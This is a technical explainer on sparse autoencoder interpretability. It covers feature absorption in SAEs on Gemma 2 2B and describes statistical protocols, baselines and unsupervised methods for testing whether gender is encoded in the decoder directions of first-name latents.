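*A is for Absorption* provides the clearest evidence that a token-specific latent can hold a shared concept. The study begins with artificial data made from four features, which are orthogonal unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 is present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. Each input is the sum of the features present in it.

The researchers trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million such inputs. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each, with the correct decoder direction. The researchers then changed feature 1 so that it occurred only together with feature 0, as "short" can occur only together with "starts with S". Features 2 and 3 still got clean latents, but the other two latents changed:

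| Latent | When it fires | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General | Feature 0 is present without feature 1 | Feature 0 |
| Specific | Feature 1 is present | Feature 0 + feature 1 |

The general latent appears to detect feature 0 correctly, except that it does not fire when feature 1 is present. On those inputs, the specific latent adds both features to the reconstruction. Its encoder responds only to feature 1, so the shared feature, feature 0, is visible only in its decoder. The name latents in the names-only dictionary have the same structure.

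The study also proves that absorption lowers the loss. In the proof, δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and the specific latent's decoder vector is feature 1 plus δ times feature 0. When both features are present, the general latent fires at 1 − δ and the specific latent at 1. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the summed activation is 2 − δ, so the loss is lowest at full absorption.

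In this proof, the specific latent's decoder vector grows longer as δ increases, which many SAEs do not allow. If every decoder vector must have length one, the specific latent would have to fire at √(1 + δ²) instead of 1. At δ = 1, the summed activation would then fall from 2 to about 1.41, rather than to 1, so absorption would still reduce the loss.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* gives a more general version of this result. In an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when another particular latent fires. The shared dictionary breaks this rule because its "Mary" latent fires only when the female latent does. Real SAEs satisfied the paper's conditions on their own training data but violated them more as the data became less similar to the training data.

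Absorption can also be partial. In another experiment, the researchers varied the strength of feature 0 slightly. When both features had a strength of 1, the specific latent fired at 1.27 and the general latent fired weakly, at 0.22. When feature 0 had a strength of 0.90, the general latent fell to 0.12, and at 0.75 it did not fire. The specific latent adds a nearly fixed amount of feature 0, and the general latent makes up the difference when that is too little. A female-name latent could make up the difference in the same way for "Mary" near "nurse".

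The researchers also tested a looser hierarchy, in which feature 1 occurred with feature 0 in 95% of cases and alone in the other 5%. The general latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1 when feature 0 was alone. The specific latent had absorbed some of the shared feature, but less than with a strict hierarchy. Absorption also appeared in an SAE that limits the number of active latents instead of penalizing their activations.

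### The "short" latent in Gemma 2 2B

To look for absorption in a language model, the researchers gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples and asked it for the first letter of single-token words. They trained linear probes for each letter on the activations at the word's token, then looked for the same information in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs.

In an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, and F1 is high only if a latent fires on most of the correct words and on few others. Latent 6510 fired on most S words in a sample prompt but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, fired instead.

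The decoder direction of latent 1085 had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510, the general S latent. But on "short", latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on S words, so it added about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 normally would. This is an example of the reconstruction argument in a real model, and it shows that a latent with a small cosine can still carry the shared concept.

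The researchers then tested whether the model used this part of the latent. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured the change in the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. On "short", removing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5.

Removing the latent also removes other information about the word "short", which could have caused that effect. To test this, the researchers removed the probe direction from the latent's decoder direction and repeated the experiment. Ablating what was left had no significant effect. The latent's effect on spelling therefore came from its small S component, which made up only about 1.4% of the decoder direction's squared length (0.12²).

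In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to change the letter the model named. They switched off the general latent for the correct letter and switched on the one for another letter. In the best SAEs at layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but the effect was complete for some words and absent for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because switching off the general latent does nothing to a word whose own latent supplies the letter. However, the experiment did not isolate the cause.

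### How the study measures absorption

To find out how common such cases are, the researchers defined an absorption rate:

absorption rate = number of absorptions / number of words the probe classifies correctly as starting with the letter

The numerator takes several steps to find:

1. Find the main latents for the letter, using the study's test for feature splitting. An additional latent counts as a main latent if it raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03.
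2. Find words that the probe on activations classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires. If a letter had more than 200 of these words, the researchers used a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate the effect of removing each active latent on those words.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

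The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They report that any F1 threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 would work about equally well, as would any lead between 0.5 and 3.0. The cosine threshold mainly saves computing time by excluding latents unrelated to the letter. Most absorbing latents had cosines between about 0.05 and 0.15, so the "short" latent is typical.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones. Rates were higher in wider SAEs (about 65,000 latents compared with about 16,000) and in sparser ones. They varied widely between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers. The researchers also found absorption in smaller sets of SAEs that they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. A higher L0 reduced absorption but made the letter latents fire on many words that did not start with the letter.

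The rate is probably an underestimate because it excludes words where the main latent fires weakly and words where several latents share the absorbed letter. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Around that depth, the model copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where it gives the answer. Removing a latent at the word's position then has little effect, whether or not its decoder direction includes the letter.

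The study proposes an alternative for later layers that replaces the ablation with a share of the probe's reading:

f_l(x)·(w·d_l) / (w·x) > τ

Here l is the candidate latent and τ is a threshold. The left side is the latent's term in the reconstruction argument, divided by the total. This version also allows several latents to absorb a concept together, but it no longer shows that the model uses the result. It would need another adjustment for gender, because a name that is common for both women and men may have a reading near zero, and dividing by it would make the share meaningless.

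### From first letters to first names

The spelling result shows that a latent for one word can contain a concept that thousands of other words share, in a form the model uses. The same could plausibly be true of gender, because "Mary" is an example of a female name in roughly the way "short" is an example of a word starting with S. However, the two cases also differ in ways that limit the comparison.

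The gender that a name suggests is a statistical tendency that depends on the population and the context, whereas the first letter of "short" is fixed. This makes names more like the toy experiments with varying strengths and imperfect co-occurrence, where absorption was only partial. A model might also represent gender more weakly at the name, or only in some layers. If the activations don't contain the concept, the reconstruction argument gives no reason to expect it in the decoder directions.

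Gender also has two sides in this setting, while "starts with S" is either present or absent. In most SAEs, latent activations are never negative, so one latent cannot be positive for female names and negative for male names. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that this restriction splits such concepts into separate latents for each side, or loses one side. Name latents avoid this problem because decoder directions can have negative entries, so the "John" latent's direction can include −g while its activation is positive.

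The most important difference from the spelling case is that an SAE may have no general latent for gender. For spelling, latent 6510 fires on most S words. Its decoder direction is learned from many different words and had a cosine of about 0.6 with the probe. A researcher who knew nothing about spelling could find this latent, guess what it represents, and use its direction to look for the missing part in other latents. If the SAE has only name latents, the researcher has no such starting point, because each latent looks like a detector for a single name.

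The absorption rate would also give confusing results. Suppose the task is to pick out female names from all tokens, and every female name is equally common and has its own latent. With 20 names, each of the first 17 latents raises the F1 score by more than the threshold, so the procedure would count 17 main latents and classify the case mostly as feature splitting. With 100 names, a second latent raises the score by only about 0.02, which is below the threshold. The procedure would stop after one latent, such as the one for "Mary", and treat it as the main latent for female names. The other 99 names could then all count as absorptions, although there was never a general latent for female names.

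Without a general latent, the names may or may not share a common direction. In the names-only dictionary they do, because the activations contain g. But a model could in principle store the gender of each name in its own direction. Each name latent would still reconstruct its vector perfectly, and the reconstruction argument would still hold, because it applies to any w, including a probe that had only memorized the names. Only a test on names that were not used to choose w can distinguish the two cases.

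## How is a labelled concept tested for in decoder directions?

Gender is readable from the decoder directions if a direction found using some names also classifies held-out names by gender. No published study appears to have run this test on name latents, but each part of it is common in research on probes and SAEs.

### The protocol

1. Choose the name latents. A researcher runs ordinary text through the model and the SAE, and keeps each latent whose activations fall almost entirely on one first name and its spelling variants.
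2. Label the names. Population records give the share of people with each name who are female. A strict rule labels a name female if this share is above 95% and male if it is below 5%.
3. Choose a layer. A probe on the model's activations shows where gender is easiest to read. This choice should use only the training names from step 5, because trying 26 layers on the test names and reporting the best one would make chance results look good.
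4. Normalise the decoder vectors by dividing each one by its length, d/‖d‖.
5. Split the names, with about 80% for training and 20% for testing.
6. Find a direction with the training names and use it to classify the test names. The score is the average of the accuracy on female names and the accuracy on male names, so that guessing the more common gender every time scores only 50%.

The choice of latents must not favor those that contain gender. Cho and colleagues' second detection method would be unsuitable because it selects latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a token embedding. If the embeddings of names contain gender, the selected directions will tend to contain it too. Selecting latents by their activations avoids this bias.

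An and colleagues' 50% cutoff keeps more names than the strict rule, but it groups a name whose bearers are 51% female with "Mary". Normalising the decoder vectors matters because their length can be arbitrary, since doubling a vector and halving its latent's activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

The training and test sets have to be split by name, not by latent or sentence. If an SAE has one latent for "Mary" and another for "MARY", both latents have to go in the same set. *A is for Absorption* split its words 80/20 in the same way, and evaluated both its spelling probes and the SAEs only on words the probes had not been trained on.

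### Three ways to find a direction

The direction can come from the model's activations. A linear probe trained on the activation vectors of the training names has a weight vector w, and the test is the cosine between w and the decoder direction of each test name:

cos(d, w) = (d·w) / (‖d‖·‖w‖)

If the cosines are mostly higher for female names than for male names, the decoder directions contain gender. *A is for Absorption* used this measure for first letters. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) used the closely related product w·d to find which concepts a classifier relied on to detect blond hair in photographs.

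This test needs few name latents, since the probe can learn from thousands of activation vectors. But the rest of each sentence must not indicate the name's gender. If "her" often comes before the female names, the probe may learn a direction for the context instead of the name. Using the same sentences for every name prevents this.

A difference of means uses only the decoder vectors. Let m_F be the average decoder vector of the female training names and m_M the average for the male ones. Then

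v = m_F − m_M

score(d) = v·d − v·(m_F + m_M)/2

A positive score means that the name is closer to the female average than to the male one.

Logistic regression on the decoder vectors also needs no activations. It models the probability that a name is female as

P(female) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·d + b))

and chooses the vector a and the bias b to minimise

Σ log(1 + e^−y(a·d + b)) + λ‖a‖²

over the training names, where y is +1 for female names and −1 for male ones. The penalty λ keeps the weights small. Logistic regression can outperform the difference of means if the names vary a lot along directions unrelated to gender, because it can give those directions less weight. It can also fit noise more easily.

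### Why a probe on the code fails on new names

In the names-only dictionary, a probe trained on the code using only Mary and John examples learns nothing about the Sarah and David latents. Both latents are zero in every training example, so their weights don't affect how well the probe fits, and a weight penalty keeps those weights at zero.

The table compares this probe, whose weights are +1 and −1, with the difference between the decoder vectors of Mary and John. The code lists the latents in the order Mary, Sarah, John, David.

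| Name | Code | Score from the code | Score from the decoder difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary (training) | (√5, 0, 0, 0) | 2.24 | 1.2 |
| John (training) | (0, 0, √5, 0) | −2.24 | −1.2 |
| Sarah (test) | (0, √5, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.4 |
| David (test) | (0, 0, 0, √5) | 0 | −0.4 |

In the code, "Sarah" is exactly as far from "Mary" as from "John", so the code doesn't show which latents are similar. The decoder vectors do, because each includes g or −g. Logistic regression on the decoder vectors of Mary and John gives the same direction as the difference of means, so it also classifies Sarah and David correctly.

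A probe trained on the code can still help to find a direction if a researcher maps its weights back through the decoder. Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026), in *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, did this for neural networks that grade spoken English, with the speaker's gender among the concepts they tested. They trained a linear classifier on the code, with weights c, and computed

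direction = W_dec·c / ‖W_dec·c‖

In the example, c is +1 for Mary and −1 for John, so the mapped direction, W_dec·c, is the difference between their two decoder vectors. This direction can classify Sarah even though the probe that produced it could not. Labroo and colleagues warn that the direction may be unreliable if the SAE reconstructs the concept poorly. They also treat it only as a direction, because the classifier's bias does not carry over cleanly.

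Real SAEs usually have other latents active on "Sarah", so a probe on the code may do better than chance on new names. If it does, at least one latent probably responds to many names of the same gender. Refitting the probe on its strongest latent would show whether one latent is enough, as *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did for laughter, emotion and accent.

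The experiments in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* are consistent with this weakness of codes. The researchers trained probes in the usual way and tested them on eight datasets that differed from the training data. Some tests changed the language, altered the spelling of names, or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Probes on the SAE code often generalized worse than logistic regression on the activations. The study did not establish whether missing weights for unfamiliar names were the cause.

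### Perfect separation can be meaningless

If an SAE for GPT-2 Small has fewer than several hundred name latents, logistic regression fitted to all of their decoder directions could separate any two groups of them. Perfect separation of the female and male names would therefore be no evidence of a gender direction.

A counting formula associated with Thomas Cover gives the number of ways to label N points that a linear classifier with D adjustable weights can fit:

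C(N, D) = 2·[binom(N−1, 0) + binom(N−1, 1) + … + binom(N−1, D−1)]

Here binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and is zero if k is larger than n. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, proved the formula by adding one point at a time, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a shorter proof. If some boundary that fits the existing labels can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so both labels are possible; otherwise only one is possible. This gives C(N+1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D−1), which leads to the formula.

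The bias counts as a weight, so D is one more than the number of dimensions, or 3 in a plane. A straight line can split three points into two labelled groups in all 8 possible ways, but four points in only 14 of 16. The formula assumes the points are in general position, which rules out arrangements such as three points on one line.

GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so D is 769. For up to 769 names, the formula gives 2^N, meaning a linear classifier could fit every possible labelling. An and colleagues' 470 names are well below this limit. At 1,538 names, a linear classifier could still fit half of all labellings, but at 1,700 it could fit fewer than 1 in 10,000. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so its limit for fitting every labelling is 2,305 names.

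Cover also asked when a perfect fit determines the label of a new point. It never does when there are no more training points than dimensions, because for any labelling of the training points, some perfectly fitting boundaries put the new point in one group and some put it in the other. Cover's analysis did not consider that points of the same category might cluster together. A shared gender direction would produce such clustering, so accuracy on new names, unlike accuracy on the training names, is informative about whether one exists.

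Suppose the four names are grouped arbitrarily, with Mary and David in one group and Sarah and John in the other. A linear classifier can separate the groups perfectly because the four decoder vectors are linearly independent. But a difference of means trained on Mary and John puts Sarah with Mary and David with John, so both predictions are wrong. If it is trained on Mary and Sarah instead, it gives John and David a score of zero.

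Real decoder vectors may not be in general position, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) explains that fewer labellings are then separable. According to *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020), if the points lie in a smaller linear subspace, the formula applies with that subspace's dimension. Cho and colleagues estimated that the decoder vectors of single-token latents in GPT-2's first layer have an intrinsic dimension of about 60, compared with 118 for other latents. This does not lower the limit from 769 names to about 60, because their estimate also allows for curved surfaces, and points on a curved 60-dimensional surface can spread across all 768 dimensions.

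### How large a cosine can chance produce?

The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard deviation is about 0.021. The "short" latent's cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S is almost six standard deviations above zero. A cosine of 0.025 is only 1.2 standard deviations above zero, and in an SAE with 16,384 random decoder directions, about 1,900 would exceed that value by chance. The absorption rate can still use 0.025 as a cutoff because the metric also requires a large ablation effect.

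The same cosine is weaker evidence in a smaller model. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.036, so 0.12 is 3.3 standard deviations above zero. Among 24,576 random directions, about 11 would exceed 0.12. These chance matches matter mainly when a researcher finds the "Mary" latent by searching the whole SAE for high cosines, rather than choosing it beforehand.

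Actual decoder vectors are not spread evenly in all directions, so these figures are only a starting point. The average cosine of 0.103 between single-token latents in GPT-2's first layer implies that their average vector has a length of about 0.32. If a gender probe had a cosine of 0.3 with that average vector, single-token latents would have an average cosine of about 0.1 with the probe, whether they were for "Mary", "John" or "follow". Comparing female with male names removes this common offset. Comparing the names with other single-token latents instead of random directions also helps.

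Clustering can also increase the spread of the cosines. If the probe and all the decoder vectors were random vectors in the same 60-dimensional subspace, the standard deviation would be 0.13, and a cosine of 0.12 would be unremarkable.

Searching through many latents makes the problem worse. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with "knockoffs", artificial copies of the latents' activations that have similar correlations to the originals but no connection of their own to the labels. A latent counts as a discovery only if it is sufficiently more useful to a classifier than its copy. Among the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, this method selected 129 as relevant to the sentiment of film reviews, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. The other 383 may still carry some signal. For the name test, a simpler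 precaution is to fix the list of name latents in advance and judge them as a group.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A researcher can estimate chance performance by shuffling the gender labels among the names and repeating the whole procedure hundreds of times, from finding a direction to scoring the test names. The results show how often chance alone matches the real score. With 10 female and 10 male test names, random guessing gets at least 14 right about 6% of the time and at least 15 right about 2% of the time. A score of 70% (14 right) would therefore be weak evidence.

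Control tasks are a related way to check whether a probe may be memorizing words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, then trained probes to predict these tags from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random tags.

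| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were equally good at the real task, but the neural network had far more capacity to memorize. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer. Choosing a layer by accuracy alone may therefore favor one where words are easier to memorize.

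A probe trained on all four names in the names-only code fits random labels as well as real ones, so its selectivity is zero. But if the test names are new, no probe can beat chance on a control task, because the training names carry no information about the test names' random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a related criticism, that the best model for a control task memorizes the words and guesses the most frequent tag for new ones. In the name test, a control task therefore mainly checks for mistakes. An accuracy clearly above 50% on random labels would suggest a leak, such as "Mary" in the training set and "MARY" in the test set.

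### Does the SAE add anything?

Because the decoder directions of single-token latents resemble token embeddings, a successful test might reflect gender information that was already in those embeddings. A baseline is to run the same test on the token embeddings, with the same names and split. If the embeddings do just as well, the decoder directions have preserved gender information, but the SAE has not revealed anything that was hard to find without it.

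A stricter version of the test first removes each name's own embedding direction from its decoder vector. At a cosine of 0.67, the average in Cho and colleagues' GPT-2 data, the embedding direction accounts for about 45% of the decoder vector's squared length. If the remaining 55% still predicts the gender of new names, some of the gender information came from elsewhere, perhaps from the layers between the embedding and the autoencoder.

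SAEs with random parts provide another baseline. Korznikov and colleagues trained three such variants on Gemma 2 2B, each with 73,728 latents, and compared them with ordinary SAEs. The frozen-decoder variant keeps its random initial decoder vectors and learns only when to use them. The frozen-encoder variant keeps random encoder vectors and learns the decoder and the activation thresholds. The soft-frozen variant trains its decoder vectors but keeps each one's cosine similarity to its random initial vector at 0.8 or higher.

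These variants did surprisingly well on standard tests. In one setting, probes limited to a single latent predicted concepts such as a person's profession or a news story's topic with an accuracy of 0.70 for both the frozen-decoder SAE and the ordinary one. The frozen-encoder SAE reached 0.65. The researchers suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. A probe on the code can therefore succeed even when the decoder directions are random.

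The frozen-decoder variant should find the test on decoder directions harder to pass, because training cannot change its vectors to encode gender. Its score on new names should be close to 50%. The score could be slightly higher if training assigned female names to latents whose random directions already pointed slightly towards g, so the baseline is still worth measuring. Korznikov and colleagues also drew some of their random vectors from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations. These vectors make a fairer comparison than evenly spread ones because they share some of the clustering of real activations.

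Success with the other two variants would be less surprising. A soft-frozen vector can have a component of up to 0.6 at right angles to its starting point, which is more than the 0.45 needed to represent gender in the names-only dictionary. If a random encoder produced a latent that fired only on "Mary", training would point its decoder vector towards whatever "Mary" activations had in common, including gender, so the vector would be close to an average of activation vectors.

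An even simpler baseline uses no SAE. A researcher can average the activation vectors for each name, subtract the average over all names in the training set, and run the test on the results. If these averages do as well as the decoder vectors, the test shows that the activations contain a shared direction and that the SAE preserved it, but gives no reason to prefer the SAE for finding it.

### Names differ in more than gender

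A direction can classify new names correctly without representing gender. Many female names in English end in "a", and language models encode some information about spelling. Suppose 60% of the female names in a test end in "a", but 5% of the male names do. A classifier that used only the last letter would score (60% + 95%)/2, or 77.5%. Testing on held-out names does not solve this, because they follow the same spelling pattern.

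Other differences between the groups can have the same effect. If the female names are rarer on average, the direction may separate common tokens from rare ones. If more of the male names are English and more of the female names are Spanish, it may represent the names' origin. The groups can also differ in length. Some names, such as "Mark", "Bill", "Grace" and "Rose", are also ordinary words, and a latent for the word may also respond to the name.

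The usual remedy is to match each female name with a male name that has the same origin and ending and a similar frequency and length. "Amanda" and "Joshua", for example, both have six letters and end in "a". But few common male names end in "a", so strict matching may leave too few pairs. A researcher could instead train on all the names and report the score separately for exceptions, such as male names that end in "a" and female names that do not.

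Restricted shuffling keeps more of the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used it for a similar problem, in which a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning helped predict the label. The study shuffled labels only among states at the same position, so a probe could use only position to predict the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

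For names, the equivalent is to shuffle gender labels only among names with the same ending. A classifier that uses only the ending would do about as well on these shuffled labels as on the real ones, so any advantage on the real labels would have to come from something other than the ending. The labels can also be shuffled among names of the same origin, or within bands of frequency and length.

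### Why the test can miss gender

There may be too few name latents for this test. In Gemma 2 2B with Google's SAEs, Cho and colleagues used a decoder-based method and found between 51 and 157 single-token latents per layer. If the survey's overall share of proper nouns applied here, roughly 4 to 13 of these per layer would be for proper nouns, and not all of those would be first names. A real test would need a wider SAE or looser criteria.

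The four-name example makes the test look easier than it is, because its identity directions are exactly at right angles to each other and gender is a fifth of each vector's squared length. In a harder case, the identity component is eight units long, so each vector has a cosine of about 0.12 with g, and the identity directions are random in the other 767 dimensions. The table gives the expected accuracy of a difference of means on new names in this case.

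| Training names per gender | Accuracy on new names |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 73% |
| 5 | about 91% |
| 10 | about 97% |

With a single pair of names, chance overlaps between identity directions are larger than the gender signal. Averaging over more names reduces the overlaps but leaves the signal unchanged. In a real model, where names also differ systematically in origin and frequency, the test would probably need even more names.

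Other latents may hold the gender component, as in the shared dictionary, in which case a test on the name latents alone would fail. An SAE might also have separate latents for "Mary" in a religious text and "Mary" in a novel, with different amounts of gender in each. A researcher can check by adding up the decoder vectors of all the latents that fire on a name, each multiplied by its average activation. If gender can be found in the sums but not in the name latents, other latents supply it.

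All three tests would miss a nonlinear encoding. Suppose English female names point along g and English male names along −g, but the signs are reversed for names of another origin. With equal numbers of names from each origin, the two origins cancel out in each gender's average, even though gender is easy to read once the origin is known. A small neural network could detect such a pattern. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used one to check its linear probes on artificial tasks, and in one case the accuracy rose only from 0.961 to 0.969. With a few dozen names, though, a neural network could memorize them so easily that its failure on new names would be weak evidence that no such pattern exists.

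### What each result would show

The tests are most useful when run together, alongside a probe on the model's activations. In the table, a test "succeeds" if it classifies new names better than the shuffled-label control.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The probe fails on the activations of new names | The layer has no shared linear direction for gender, or the probe had too few training names |
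| The probe succeeds on activations, but all three decoder tests fail | Gender is in other latents or in the reconstruction error, or its component in the name latents is too weak to detect |
| The probe direction classifies decoder vectors, but the two decoder-only methods fail | The name latents contain gender, but there are too few of them to find its direction without activations |
| The decoder-only methods succeed, but the probe direction fails | The decoder vectors share something that correlates with gender, such as spelling or origin, or the probe learned the wrong direction |
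| All three succeed, but lose their advantage on matched names | The directions mainly reflect differences such as ending or frequency |
| All three succeed on matched names, but do no better than token embeddings | The SAE preserved a gender direction that was already present in the input vectors |
| All three succeed on matched names and outperform the embeddings and frozen-decoder SAEs | The name latents share a learned gender direction that is clearer than in the input vectors |

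Names between the 5% and 95% cutoffs provide a further check. If the direction represents how often a name refers to women in text, the score should rise gradually with the share of people with that name who are female. If the direction were based on spelling, there would be no reason for "Jordan" or "Taylor" to score in the middle.

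## Can the shared part be found without labels?

The labelled tests work only for a concept the researcher already has in mind. Someone who finds a hundred latents that each fire on one name may not know whether gender, origin or spelling connects them. Several methods first look for shared structure in the decoder directions, and need labels only afterwards, to interpret it.

### Principal component analysis

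Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It first subtracts the average vector from each one. A vector's score along a direction is its dot product with that direction, and the first component is the direction with the largest sum of squared scores. This sum is the component's eigenvalue. Each later component has the largest sum among directions at right angles to all earlier components.

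Take the names-only dictionary and enlarge it to 100 names, 50 of each gender. As with four names, the dot product of two decoder directions is 0.2 within a gender and −0.2 between genders, and each direction has 1 with itself. To get the eigenvalue for gender, pick any female name, add up its dot products with the female names and subtract those with the male names:

1 + 49·0.2 − 50·(−0.2) = (100 + 4)/5 = 20.8

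The other 98 components contain only identity and each have an eigenvalue of 0.8. The eigenvalues sum to 99.2, so gender accounts for about 21% of the variance, 26 times as much as any other component.

The first component has a cosine of 0.98 with g. All female names score 0.46 on it and all male names −0.46, or the reverse, because PCA doesn't fix the sign. A difference of means would give the same direction, but PCA doesn't need gender labels to compute it.

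Gender stands out because its contribution adds up across names, while each identity direction belongs to only one name. With only four names, the gender eigenvalue is 1.6, against 0.8 for the others. Gender is also harder to detect when its component is weaker relative to the identity component. If the identity component is eight units long instead of two, the gender eigenvalue for 100 names falls to 2.5, against about 1 for the others. Chance overlaps between the identity directions would narrow that gap further.

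Subtracting the average removes whatever all the names have in common, such as a component for being a first name, so PCA shows only how the names differ.

#### Real names share more than gender

Names also differ in origin, frequency and spelling, and many names share each of these properties. Suppose half the names of each gender are Spanish and half are English, and the activations include an origin component 1.5 times as long as the gender component. The first component then separates Spanish from English names, with an eigenvalue of 31.6, and the second separates the genders, with an eigenvalue of 14.3.

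PCA can also mix two properties of similar strength. Suppose origin and gender are equally strong, and 30 of the 50 female names and 20 of the 50 male names are Spanish. The first component has the Spanish female names at one end, the English male names at the other, and the remaining 40 names at zero. The second has the English female names at one end and the Spanish male names at the other. The gender direction lies almost exactly in the plane these components span, but neither component matches it.

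A researcher should therefore look at the space of the first few components as a whole. Labels are also much more informative in this smaller space. In 768 dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of 100 names. In a plane, by Cover's formula, a line can produce only 9,902 of the roughly 10³⁰ possible labellings. A line that separates the female names from the male ones is therefore very unlikely to exist by chance, as long as the researcher chose the plane without looking at gender.

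Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, applied related methods to families of words such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear". They used Pythia-160m and took the families from WordNet, a database of word meanings. For each family, they computed a shared direction from the model's activations, then measured the difference between how closely SAE decoder directions matched the shared direction and how closely they matched the directions for the individual words. Their theory of when an SAE should favor a shared direction predicted how this difference would vary between families. On families not used to develop the method, the rank correlation with the prediction was −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, after controlling for family size. Randomly assembled families did not reproduce these correlations.

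The best way to compute the shared direction depended on the layer. The average worked at layer 6, but at layer 11 it did no better with the real families than with random ones, and the researchers used the first principal component instead. They did not match the random families on word frequency and spelling at the same time, so the result has the same weakness as an unmatched test on names. It also relies on WordNet's word groupings.

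### The parallelogram test

An older approach builds on the finding that, in word vectors, "woman" minus "man" roughly equals "queen" minus "king". The four words therefore form an approximate parallelogram, with gender along one pair of sides and royalty along the other. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) proves that the vectors for four items must form an exact parallelogram if the items cover every combination of two yes-or-no properties and the vectors encode both properties exactly in as few dimensions as possible. Trained embeddings do not meet these conditions, and the paper attributes their approximate parallelograms to word co-occurrence statistics.

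First names are poorly suited to this test even when gender is perfectly linear. In the names-only dictionary, the difference between Mary and John is (2g + 2u_Mary − 2u_John)/√5. Its cosine with the difference between Sarah and David is only 1/3, because each difference also includes the identity components of its two names. By contrast, "king" and "queen" could differ in little except gender.

Analogy scores also require a single expected answer, which names don't have. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to compute a vector such as Mary − John + David, rank all candidates by their cosine with it, and check whether the expected answer is near the top. In the names-only dictionary, Mary ranks first with 0.62 and David second with 0.37, and every other female name ties at 0.12, so "Sarah" is no better an answer than "Julia".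 A fairer score for names would exclude the three input names and count how many of the top candidates are female.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, ran a large-scale search for parallelograms in Gemma 2 2B. They computed the differences between all pairs of vectors and grouped similar differences with K-means clustering. Each cluster should correspond to one relation, such as country to capital. The search found mostly noise among SAE decoder directions.

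To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the model's own activations in early layers, where many latents each respond to a single token, using word pairs with known relations. The first principal component of the differences at layer 0 mainly tracked the difference in length between the words' last tokens. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" and "Bern", and this difference distorted the expected shape. They call such properties distractors, and could not always tell what a distractor represented.

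They removed the distractors with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which looks for directions w that make this ratio large:

(wᵀ·B·w) / (wᵀ·W·w)

B measures how much the average differences vary between relations, and W measures how much individual differences vary within a relation. Word length varies widely among country–capital pairs, so it raises W and LDA gives it little weight. After LDA, the clusters were much tighter and the parallelograms clearer.

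This success does not carry over directly to unlabelled decoder directions. LDA needs labels for which relation each word pair belongs to, and Li and colleagues applied it to activations rather than decoder directions. It can also overfit, like a linear classifier, so tighter clusters are convincing only for word pairs left out of the fit. The noisy first search is more relevant to name latents, but it covered a whole dictionary, and a search limited to names would have far fewer unrelated differences to sort through.

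### Meta-SAEs

PCA gives every name a score on every component. A sparse method instead describes each name with just a few parts, such as "female" and "Spanish". Leask and colleagues built one by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first:

1. They took an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with 49,152 latents and treated each decoder direction as one training example. No text passes through the model at this stage.
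2. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents of its own, called meta-latents, to rebuild these directions. On average, it used four meta-latents for each direction.
3. To interpret a meta-latent, they collected the original latents that activated it and asked GPT-4o-mini, a language model, what those latents had in common.

The result is an approximate sum for each decoder direction,

d ≈ a₁·m₁ + a₂·m₂ + a₃·m₃ + a₄·m₄ + b

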